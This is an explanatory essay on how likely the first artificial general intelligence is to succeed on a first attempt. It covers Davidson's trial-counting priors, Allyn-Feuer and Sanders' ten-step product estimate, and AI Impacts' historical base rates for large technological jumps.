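# Could the first artificial general intelligence work on the first attempt? Base rates and arguments

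## What counts as a first attempt at general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers usually date the effort to build it from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, and since then AI has mostly advanced through long series of systems, each somewhat better than the last. AGI might arrive the same way. Or a team might find a new algorithm, run it on existing computers, and get general intelligence more or less at once. How likely is that sudden success, compared with gradual improvement?

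Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives numbers for the sudden case. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn mainly by imitating human text, are the wrong kind of algorithm for general intelligence. He thinks the human cortex runs a better one, which nobody has yet worked out. Once somebody does, he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming graphics chip. He puts the research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence (AI that far outdoes humans in essentially every domain) at perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions of person-years in AI 2027, a scenario in which LLMs keep improving until they reach superintelligence. He does not rule out a single training run that crosses the whole gap. These figures are guesses, and he does not defend the one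 about chips in the essay. He also estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from LLMs instead.

The answer affects how much warning there would be, because weaker systems give people something to watch and test. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* hopes that new systems will "learn badly before they learn well". The answer also affects who could build AGI first. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links a large jump to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train his new kind of algorithm once it is known, whereas LLMs need the data centres of a few giant firms.

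### AGI, designs and compute

The definition of AGI at the top leaves open some details that change the answer. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds the condition that the software must do the work for no more money than a human would cost. Without that condition, a system that matched people at everything but cost a thousand times a human wage would be the first AGI. Under Davidson's definition, it would be one of the weaker predecessors, and the first AGI would be some cheaper successor. Each condition added to the definition gives earlier systems another way to fall just short, so a demanding definition makes a long series of near-AGI systems before the first AGI look more likely, even before considering any evidence.

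"As well as a human" is also loose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ too much in skill, schooling and access to tools for the phrase to set a reference point, and that it doesn't specify what resources are allowed when comparing performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by its human authors, lists eight definitions in use. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work, and another requires it to perform at the level of the best human professionals. A third compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, so on that scale some weaker versions already exist.

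Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that the RAND review summarises, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, two questions that a casual reader might take for the same one. Some of the 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since automation also requires employers to adopt the machines.

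Under permissive definitions, AGI may already exist. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports speculation, from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei among others, that some current commercial models have reached a kind of AGI. If so, the first AGI was the latest in a long line of models, not a first attempt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the same system can pass one definition and fail another, citing a research team's claim in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what that model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

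The likelihood of a first-attempt success therefore remains an open question only under definitions of AGI that present systems don't meet. Byrnes uses such a definition, which tests whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He holds that AGI is less about knowing things than about being able to figure them out. A sudden arrival is more plausible under this kind of definition than under a list of tasks, because a good enough learner can go from knowing little to knowing a lot without anyone redesigning it.

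A *design* is a complete combination of hardware, algorithm, data and training procedure. *Training* is the process in which a program adjusts its internal numbers, usually over many examples, until it performs better. *Compute* is the computation used to train or run an AI system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Sarma and colleagues also use the word for processing power and hardware. An *algorithmic insight* is a new idea that yields more capability from the same compute.

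Developers can improve a system by using more compute or by having better ideas. A team needs better ideas to succeed on existing machines, though the task is easier if those machines already have far more compute than the new algorithm needs. This surplus is called a compute overhang.

### Three meanings of success on the first attempt

People who ask whether AGI could "work the first time" may mean any of three events, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

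The first trial in a field's history is the first unit of research effort that could have succeeded. Davidson usually takes the unit to be a calendar year and starts the count in 1956, though he also tries units such as a year of one researcher's work or a fixed percentage increase in compute. If AGI does not yet exist, the first calendar-year trial and about seventy later ones have failed. The first-trial probability is still of interest, meaning the chance of success that a sensible person would have given before anyone tried. Davidson also considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when an amount of compute comparable with the brain's first became affordable, but that year did not produce AGI either. The count could also start when a new algorithm is discovered, but "first" would then describe the history of that idea rather than the history of the field.

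A *first full run* is the first time people build a given design and run it at full scale. AI Impacts distinguishes three uses of compute: searching through possible designs, training a particular system, and running the trained system. The first full run falls under training. The search before it can last any length of time and include any number of failures, and people commonly suppose that the search takes much more compute than the training. A design that works on its first full run may therefore follow years of failed designs.

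The third event is a *jump*, the arrival of a capability far above the previous trend, without weaker versions leading up to it. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years on a standard rating list. A jump is therefore a matter of degree, unlike a run at full scale, which either works or fails (with some room for argument about what counts as working).

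The measure doesn't work when a quantity starts at zero. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. The number of AGIs will likewise go from zero to one however AGI arrives. To tell whether there was a jump, we need to look at something broader that machines were already improving at, such as the range of paid work they can do.

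These events can happen separately. Suppose a team of ten spends three years on a new learning algorithm. It runs 4,000 small experiments, most of them an hour long on a single machine, and most of them fail. The team then combines the components that worked, trains the complete design once, for six weeks, and has an AGI. The design worked on its first full run, but this was not the field's first attempt, since researchers had been trying for seventy years. Whether there was a jump depends on what the small systems could do. There was a jump if they could solve only toy puzzles, but not if the best of them could already do half of an office clerk's job, because then weaker versions led up to the AGI.

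In a variant of this case, a bug in the code that feeds in the data ruins the six-week run. The team fixes it, and the second run works. The design has failed its first full run, but the jump is as large as before.

Byrnes predicts a jump, but not success on the first trial. He says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm without finding it, and that most of the work comes before the approach seems relevant at all. He allows for a successful first full run, but 30 person-years of research leave room for many failed runs, and his argument would still hold if they happened.

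The strict version of the opening scenario, in which the new algorithm works when first run and nothing weaker came before, needs both a jump and a successful first full run. Its probability cannot exceed the lower of their two probabilities. If, for illustration, a jump had a 10% chance and the design had a 30% chance of working first time, the strict version would have at most a 10% chance, or 3% if the two events were independent. They may well not be independent. An unusually simple algorithm would make both more likely, but a jump that nobody foresaw from small experiments suggests that those experiments were a poor guide to behaviour at full scale, which seems to make a successful first full run less likely.

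### Base rates and reference classes

Nobody can count how often AGI has worked on the first attempt, so forecasters look at comparable past cases. These cases are the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs among them. If 3 out of 40 comparable machines worked when first switched on, the base rate is 7.5%, which is a sensible starting estimate for the forty-first. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends starting from the base rate, but notes the difficulty that somebody first has to decide which events are similar.

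Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class one puts it in. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem has counterparts for all the main interpretations of probability, though it is usually thought to affect only people who define probability as a frequency. These interpretations include the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling the number a judgment.

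The arrival of AGI is hard to classify. It would achieve a central aim of a scientific field, change the nature of work, and perhaps resemble the solution of a hard mathematical problem. Davidson uses these descriptions, among others, to estimate the chance of success in the first year of effort. He gets about 1 in 170 from mathematical conjectures, and less than 1 in 130 from inventions that transformed work and society, assuming history contains two of them. His estimates from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build are 1 in 300 on a conservative reading and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one, with a lower bound of 1 in 3,000. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of sixty and come from the same class, so the estimate depends on how one reads a class's record as well as on which class one chooses. Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak.

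People can also make jumps look more common by measuring narrower things. For example, AI Impacts expects distance travelled per dollar to change more abruptly for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more abruptly for all scooters than for transport as a whole.

One defence against this is to take more than one class, compare the statistics, and think harder if they disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommends this in remarks reprinted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), as what he thinks Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in the method, would say. *Taboo “Outside View”* adds that a proper reference class needs a large sample and an especially tight analogy, and that a looser comparison is merely reasoning by analogy. Byrnes's precedents for late, sudden breakthroughs are loose comparisons. He names wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025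 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions, and he concedes that such cases are rare. The list shows that such breakthroughs happen, but it can't give a rate because it leaves out all the valuable technologies that improved gradually.

For AGI, reference classes with larger samples tend to be weaker analogies. Of Davidson's classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least informative because solving one is probably not much like building an AGI. The class he finds most relevant is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, but his data for it is a list of 11 successes, and he has to adjust for the list including only successes.

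## Probability models that count trials and multiply steps

Davidson's figures for the first year of AI research come from a model he built to estimate, from very little evidence, how likely AGI is by the end of 2036. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the compute they use, and the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. To work out what this person should believe, he has to assign a probability to success in the first trial. How relevant this probability is to whether AGI would work on the first attempt depends on what he counts as a trial.

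### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His method can also be applied to AI research. Each year of research is treated as a trial that produces AGI with probability p, which is unknown but the same every year. Before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely.

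Failures make small values of p more credible. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the person's belief in each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under these beliefs. That average is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of failures.

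By this count, AI research had failed 64 times by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. So the rule gives a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by 2036.

The same rule gives absurd results for 1956. With no failures yet, n is 0, and the chance of AGI in the first year of research is 1/2. The chance of failing ten years running is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the rule gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people in 1956 could have known that. Davidson adds that a rule that starts with far too high a probability still gives too high a probability after 64 failures.

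The result also depends on how long a trial lasts. With the same assumptions about AI research, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

### Choosing the starting odds

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the user choose the first-trial probability, which he writes as 1/N, and how quickly failures should change the user's mind.

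Laplace's rule is equivalent to pretending that the person saw one success and one failure before the first real trial. After n real failures, one observation in n + 2 is a success. Davidson generalises this. Let v be the number of imagined successes, which he calls virtual successes. If successes are to make up 1/N of the imagined observations, there must be Nv of those observations altogether. After n real failures, the share of successes is v/(Nv + n), so the chance of success on the next trial is

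1/(N + n/v).

The smaller v is, the faster the estimate falls after failures. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the field then fails for 50 years. The chance for the next year drops to 1/600 with v = 0.1, to 1/150 with v = 1, and to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 much too large, because someone who started at 1 in 100 would not be very surprised by 50 failures, and the drop to 1/105 too small. He settles on values of v between 0.5 and 1. Setting v = 1 makes N easy to interpret, because there is then an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

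His central case for calendar years is N = 300 and v = 1. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%.

If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left before the same deadline. The chance is then 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having less time left, because six more failures only lower the chance for a single year from 1/364 to 1/370.

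Seventy years of failure therefore provide limited evidence about the first-trial probability. Davidson gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, then updates on the lack of AGI by 2020. The chance of 64 straight failures was 12% for 1/10, 61% for 1/100 and 94% for 1/1,000, so the weights move to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The record counts heavily against 1/10 but does little to separate 1/100 from 1/1,000.

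Davidson gives another reason to reject high values for the first-trial probability. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible. The failures up to 2020 raise that credence to 23% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% if it is 1/10, because someone who expected quick success and didn't see it should start to suspect that success is impossible. Davidson thinks such a large update is implausible, and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

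### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The record of failure isn't enough to determine the chance of success in the first year, so Davidson uses reference classes. For most of them, he estimates a reasonable chance of success over a longer period and calculates the first-year chance from that.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least a 3% chance of success within 100 years | Above 1/3,000 |
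| The same class, conservative estimate | A 25% chance within 100 years | 1/300 |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | A 50% chance within 50 years | 1/50 |
| High-impact technology that some field was trying to build in 2020 | Ten such technologies under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| The same class, stricter bound | Fewer than 0.25 expected to arrive in ten years | Below 1/300 |
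| Technology that transforms work and society | Two cases in history, weighted by how much technological progress each year saw | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly rate at which mathematicians resolve open ones | About 1/170 |

Davidson uses the high-impact technologies of 2020 to check the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every grand project now under way, predicted several world-changing inventions per decade, something would be wrong with it. He thinks this check is highly relevant in principle but gives very little weight to the numbers he gets from it.

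He therefore favours a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, though he says others could reasonably differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more. With v = 1, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

The 1 in 300 figure is the chance of success in a calendar year of sustained effort by a whole field, not the chance that the first design for an AGI works. A field can try many designs in a year. If researchers tried 1,000 designs in the first year, each with the same chance of working, a 1 in 300 chance for the year would mean about 1 in 300,000 for each design. The real chances would not be equal, since people learn from what fails, but the example shows how much lower the chance for one design can be than the chance for the year.

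The first-trial probability also shrinks if each trial covers less time. Davidson chooses first-trial probabilities so that his forecasts stay the same whether a trial is a year or a month. An even chance of success within 299 years is an even chance within 3,588 months, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year becomes about 1/3,600 for a month.

The model also doesn't account for the number of full-scale runs or for whether AGI arrives in a jump. Suppose a team builds a new design in 2031, runs it once, and has an AGI. In the model, this is a success after 74 failures. The result would be the same if the team had needed 40 runs that year, or if a long series of near-AGI systems had come first.

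### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year in 2020, so Davidson also tries trials based on effort. He borrows a model from the economics of research. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ L A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. He takes φ to be less than 1, because in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology kept growing at a roughly steady rate.

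Solving the equation gives A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in R also has a constant chance. He uses a 1% rise in R as his trial.

AI research has been growing about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. Davidson takes 4.3% as the normal rate, the average for American research as a whole from 1930 to 2014, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as roughly 159 trials, and the next 16 years as roughly 40. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 458/498, or about 8%, nearly double the figure when each calendar year counts as one trial.

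When Davidson counts trials by compute, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. His central estimate then rises to 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to a much later starting date. Compute was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so he expected many trials by 2036.

The first trial in this version is an increase in spending from $1.00 to $1.01 at 1956 prices. This is a convenient place to start counting, not an attempt to build AGI, so its probability has almost no bearing on whether a real machine would work when first switched on.

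His overall forecast gives calendar years, researcher-years and compute an initial weight of 30% each and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, he then reduces the weight on versions of the model that gave it a higher probability of arriving by then. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%.

### Objections to counting trials

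An obvious objection is that the chance of success can't have been constant, since researchers in 1957 had almost none of the tools they would have in 1970, let alone 2020. Davidson agrees that his model is unrealistic in making AGI more likely in the first year than in any later year. He suggests starting the count later, say in 1966, or splitting AGI into several parts that researchers must finish separately. His main reply is that exactly how the chance varies from year to year hardly matters for his forecast. He expects any other reasonable model with the same assumptions about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure to change the chance for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He calls this argument inconclusive, though his own tests support it.

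That supports the forecast for 2036 but not the first-trial probability, because assuming constant chances distorts the first year's chance more than any other number in the model.

The date of the first trial is also unclear. Researchers built the first digital computers around 1945, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650, and one could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1945 instead of 1956 lowers the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.1%. Starting in 1650 lowers it to 2.3%, and starting in 5000 BC to 0.22%.

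Davidson argues, in response to the very early starting dates, that a year in the Bronze Age shouldn't count as much as a year in the 1990s. If we weight each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to about 139 modern years, and the chance for 2036 rises back to 3.1%. The starting date then makes little difference to the forecast.

The start date matters more to what the first-trial probability means. With v = 1, a person who starts at 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 failures by 1956 ends up with the same beliefs as a person who starts that year at 1/239, and both will respond to new evidence in the same way. No fact about AI makes one of them right about the "first" trial and the other wrong.

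The model also leaves out how close present systems are to AGI, because Davidson wanted a starting point that people could then adjust. In 2021 he thought this missing evidence should lower the odds for the next few years, since AI systems still fell well short of people at most things. The simplest adjustment is to assume that AGI does not arrive by 2025, which cuts his overall forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. By 2026 the missing evidence probably raises the odds instead. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain scale in the RAND review, and a forecast based only on the yearly updates would not reflect that gain.

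Davidson also says that his approach is less useful for projects with clear precursors, or where people can measure what fraction of the work is done. If AGI follows a long series of weaker versions, those versions are better evidence than a count of years. Counting trials is more useful if AGI arrives suddenly, because there would be less other evidence.

### Multiplying the parts

A first AGI needs working hardware and working software, and perhaps many separate parts within each. The rule for combining their probabilities is

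P(hardware and software both work) = P(hardware works) × P(software works, given that the hardware works).

Suppose the hardware has a 50% chance of working the first time and the software has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, knowing that the hardware works doesn't change the software's chance, and the whole system has a 50% × 20% = 10% chance of working the first time.

Now suppose that half of all teams are careful and half are hasty. A careful team has an 80% chance of getting the hardware right and a 35% chance of getting the software right. For a hasty team, the chances are 20% and 5%. Averaged over all teams, the chances are still 50% and 20%. But a careful team gets both right 28% of the time and a hasty team 1% of the time, so the overall chance of getting both right is 14.5%. Working hardware is a sign of a careful team, so when the hardware works, the chance that the software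 works rises to 29%. If the link were as strong as possible, so that software never worked without working hardware, the chance for the whole system would be 20%.

When a new algorithm runs on existing computers, most of the hardware has already run other programs for years. The hardware's chance of working is therefore close to 1, and nearly all the doubt concerns the software. Multiplying probabilities lowers the overall chance of success more when the software has many parts that must all work. If ten independent parts each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 35%.

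Davidson applies the rule to his own model. He supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skill, each with its own first-trial probability and run of trials. AGI arrives when the last achievement is complete. To keep the comparison fair, he adjusts the first-trial probabilities so that AGI always has about a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years.

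With two parts, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. After 64 years, each part has a 64/163 chance of being complete, or 39%. The chance that both are complete is 15% after 64 years and 20% after 80. Given that at least one part was still missing in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 4.2% in the single-part model and 6.9% in a model with 100 parts.

The forecast goes up slightly because success in the early years has become much less likely, so more of the 25% falls later. With one part, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300. With two parts, it is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. With three parts, each needs about a 1/60 chance, so the chance that all three succeed in the first year is 1 in 216,000. With ten parts, each needs about a 1/17 chance, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 2 trillion.

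Two people can agree that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century, and roughly agree about 2036, while their estimates for the first year differ by a factor of several billion. Their only disagreement would be about how many independent parts AGI has. If one idea supplies vision, planning and social skill together, these count as one part, and the first-year chance returns to about 1/300.

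Davidson also tries a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can finish at most one per trial. With ten steps, success in the first nine trials is impossible. After about 50 years, though, this model agrees with the simple one to within a factor of about two, because only one step might remain by then.

That agreement depends on not knowing how many parts are missing. Suppose each part starts with Laplace's even odds, and we know that researchers have tried and failed for 64 years to solve each of three particular parts. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one part is missing. Davidson points out that with independent parts, the chance would still be 0.8% even if AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had already solved 997 of them. Those successes would be no evidence that the last three parts are easy, though most people would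 find them somewhat encouraging.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses the product rule on a much larger scale. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body, and that is in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

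| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
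| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. No single estimate is extreme, and the average step, in the sense that matters for multiplication, has a 58% chance.

Most of these steps have nothing to do with whether a design works. A laboratory that built an AGI costing $1 million an hour to run would have passed the first step and failed the third. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider such expensive AGI much more likely than transformative AGI. They also don't address how many attempts a step takes. Their 60% probability for the algorithms step includes both a breakthrough that works on its first run in 2030 and one that comes after thousands of failures.

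Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their argument about algorithms on tasks that turned out to be harder than they looked. Ants have about 250,000 neurons and walk as soon as they hatch, yet robots still struggled to walk well. The OpenWorm project spent more than a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, using a complete map of its connections, but the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat properly. In 2016 the machine-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 there was a global shortage of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that something fundamental was missing and that researchers couldn't say clearly what it was.

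The step on learning speed matters for a first attempt because a design could work and still take decades to become useful. People need 20 to 30 years of experience to become chemists or lawyers, and much of it has to come in order. A cook who learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't learn faster by thinking faster. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got through 44 million games in nine hours, but only because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and at almost no cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that if AGIs had to learn at the human pace, researchers might have the right algorithms and hardware by 2043 but still have to wait until 2073 for AGIs that could work as chemists or lawyers.

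The lowest figure in the table, 16%, depends mainly on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate far more than several other forecasters do.

### Are the steps independent, and are they necessary?

Multiplying ten numbers below 1 almost always gives a small result, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The method goes wrong if the forecaster treats steps that tend to succeed together as independent, or if there are ways around a step.

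They respond to the objection that the steps are correlated by pointing out that each estimate already assumes success on the earlier steps. This assumption raises their estimate for chips and electricity considerably, to 46%, because they expect investors to build much faster once cheap AGI exists. It also raises their estimate of the risk of war, since a country that sees a rival build AGI may attack.

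This is the right method in principle, but it requires us to judge a world very unlike our own. For the step on chips, we have to picture a world in which AGI already does any job for $25 an hour and good robots are cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. But a running cost below $25 an hour should already rule out many of the cases in which AGI needs a billion wafers. If they did not fully allow for this, their 46% estimate for this step is too low.

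Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to the objection that a step could be bypassed by saying that they kept the steps general and did not assume any particular algorithm. This is a good answer for the step on algorithms but a weaker one for the step on learning speed, because thousands of copies of an AI could practise at once and share what they learn. They discuss this possibility and doubt that it would be enough, because real-world practice is slow and costly. AI may also be able to do without robots for a time, since an AI that can do research might design better robots, or better ways to train them, before it can do any physical work itself.

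Small allowances of this kind can raise the product considerably. If each of the ten steps had a one in four chance of not mattering when it failed, the 40% step would become 55%, the 16% step would become 37%, and the product of all ten would rise from 0.4% to 2.9%, about seven times as high. Ten steps at 80% each would bring the product above 10%, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that getting there takes unreasonably high probabilities.

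Progress on one step can also make up for a shortfall in another, as when better software compensates for expensive hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this within the step on running costs, where they combine ranges of guesses about how much compute AGI needs and how cheap compute will become. They estimate that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by a factor of no more than about 100 in 15 years, so they do not expect hardware alone to close the gap.

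Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" when GPT-4 was new, and by October 2026 some of their evidence was out of date. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives some reason to raise their 60% estimate for the algorithms step. They had expected rapid progress, though, and said they would not be surprised if self-driving cars succeeded commercially within the decade. The deadline is also closer, and an AI that began learning at the human pace in October 2026 would have had 16 years to learn by January 2043.

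No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far. If these risks are spread evenly over the years, getting through the period since mid-2023 raises the overall probability by about a tenth, from 0.40% to 0.44%. They probably aren't spread evenly, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the danger of war to grow as AGI gets closer.

Even an algorithmic breakthrough would not change the estimate much. If somebody found the right algorithm tomorrow and it worked on the first run, the 60% in the first row would become 100%, and the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. If it also learned faster than people do, the chance would be 1.7%. The chance would reach about 10% only if running the system also cost less than $25 an hour.

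## How often technologies have advanced in one large jump

Some technologies have advanced in one large jump, as AGI would if it arrived suddenly. AI Impacts, a project started by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, spent several years collecting such cases to find a base rate that it could apply to AI.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

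The team first collected suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, and offering between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. This produced about ninety suggestions, including inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and trends, such as building heights. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team never started or never finished work on about fifty of them.

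For each case, the team chose a measure and looked for historical data. The same invention can be measured in many ways. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, a researcher could measure, for example, the pounds of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of workers injured. The team preferred measures that had easily available data and seemed likely to show a jump, and it avoided measures that nobody cares about.

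The team then compared each new record with the earlier trend. A researcher decided whether past progress looked linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and over what period. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

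AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more. It also checks whether the new record clearly broke with the trend, and calls the jumps that did "robust". They are called clear jumps here. The check is needed because when data are sparse or noisy, a record can be a century ahead of the best estimate and still be consistent with the trend.

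When jumps are measured in years of progress, a fast-moving field needs a much larger improvement to make a jump of the same size. If some AI ability doubles every year, a new system has to be about 1,000 times better than the last one to make a ten-year jump, and about 10³⁰ times better to make a hundred-year jump. An AI system could therefore astonish people and still fall far short of a large jump by this measure.

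### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, although the summary by Katja Grace, one of its main authors, gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. That summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), reports that ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century ahead of the previous trend, and five others caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

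The table lists the ten large, clear jumps in order of date, from about 2650 BC to 1987.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
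| Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
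| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these jumps. AI Impacts treats its results as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends, because it picked trends that people already suspected of containing jumps. A smaller bias lowers the count, because the team studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps at other times. Grace considers much of the data somewhat unreliable, but she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

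Large jumps were much more common in a product's features than in how well it did its main job. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as features, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of these had a jump of more than a century of progress, counting unclear ones. Six trends tracked performance at the main job, and none had a jump that large. AGI is defined by the range of work it can do, which is closer to performance at a main job than to a feature such as size. This suggests that the 32% figure is too high for AGI, though six trends is a small sample.

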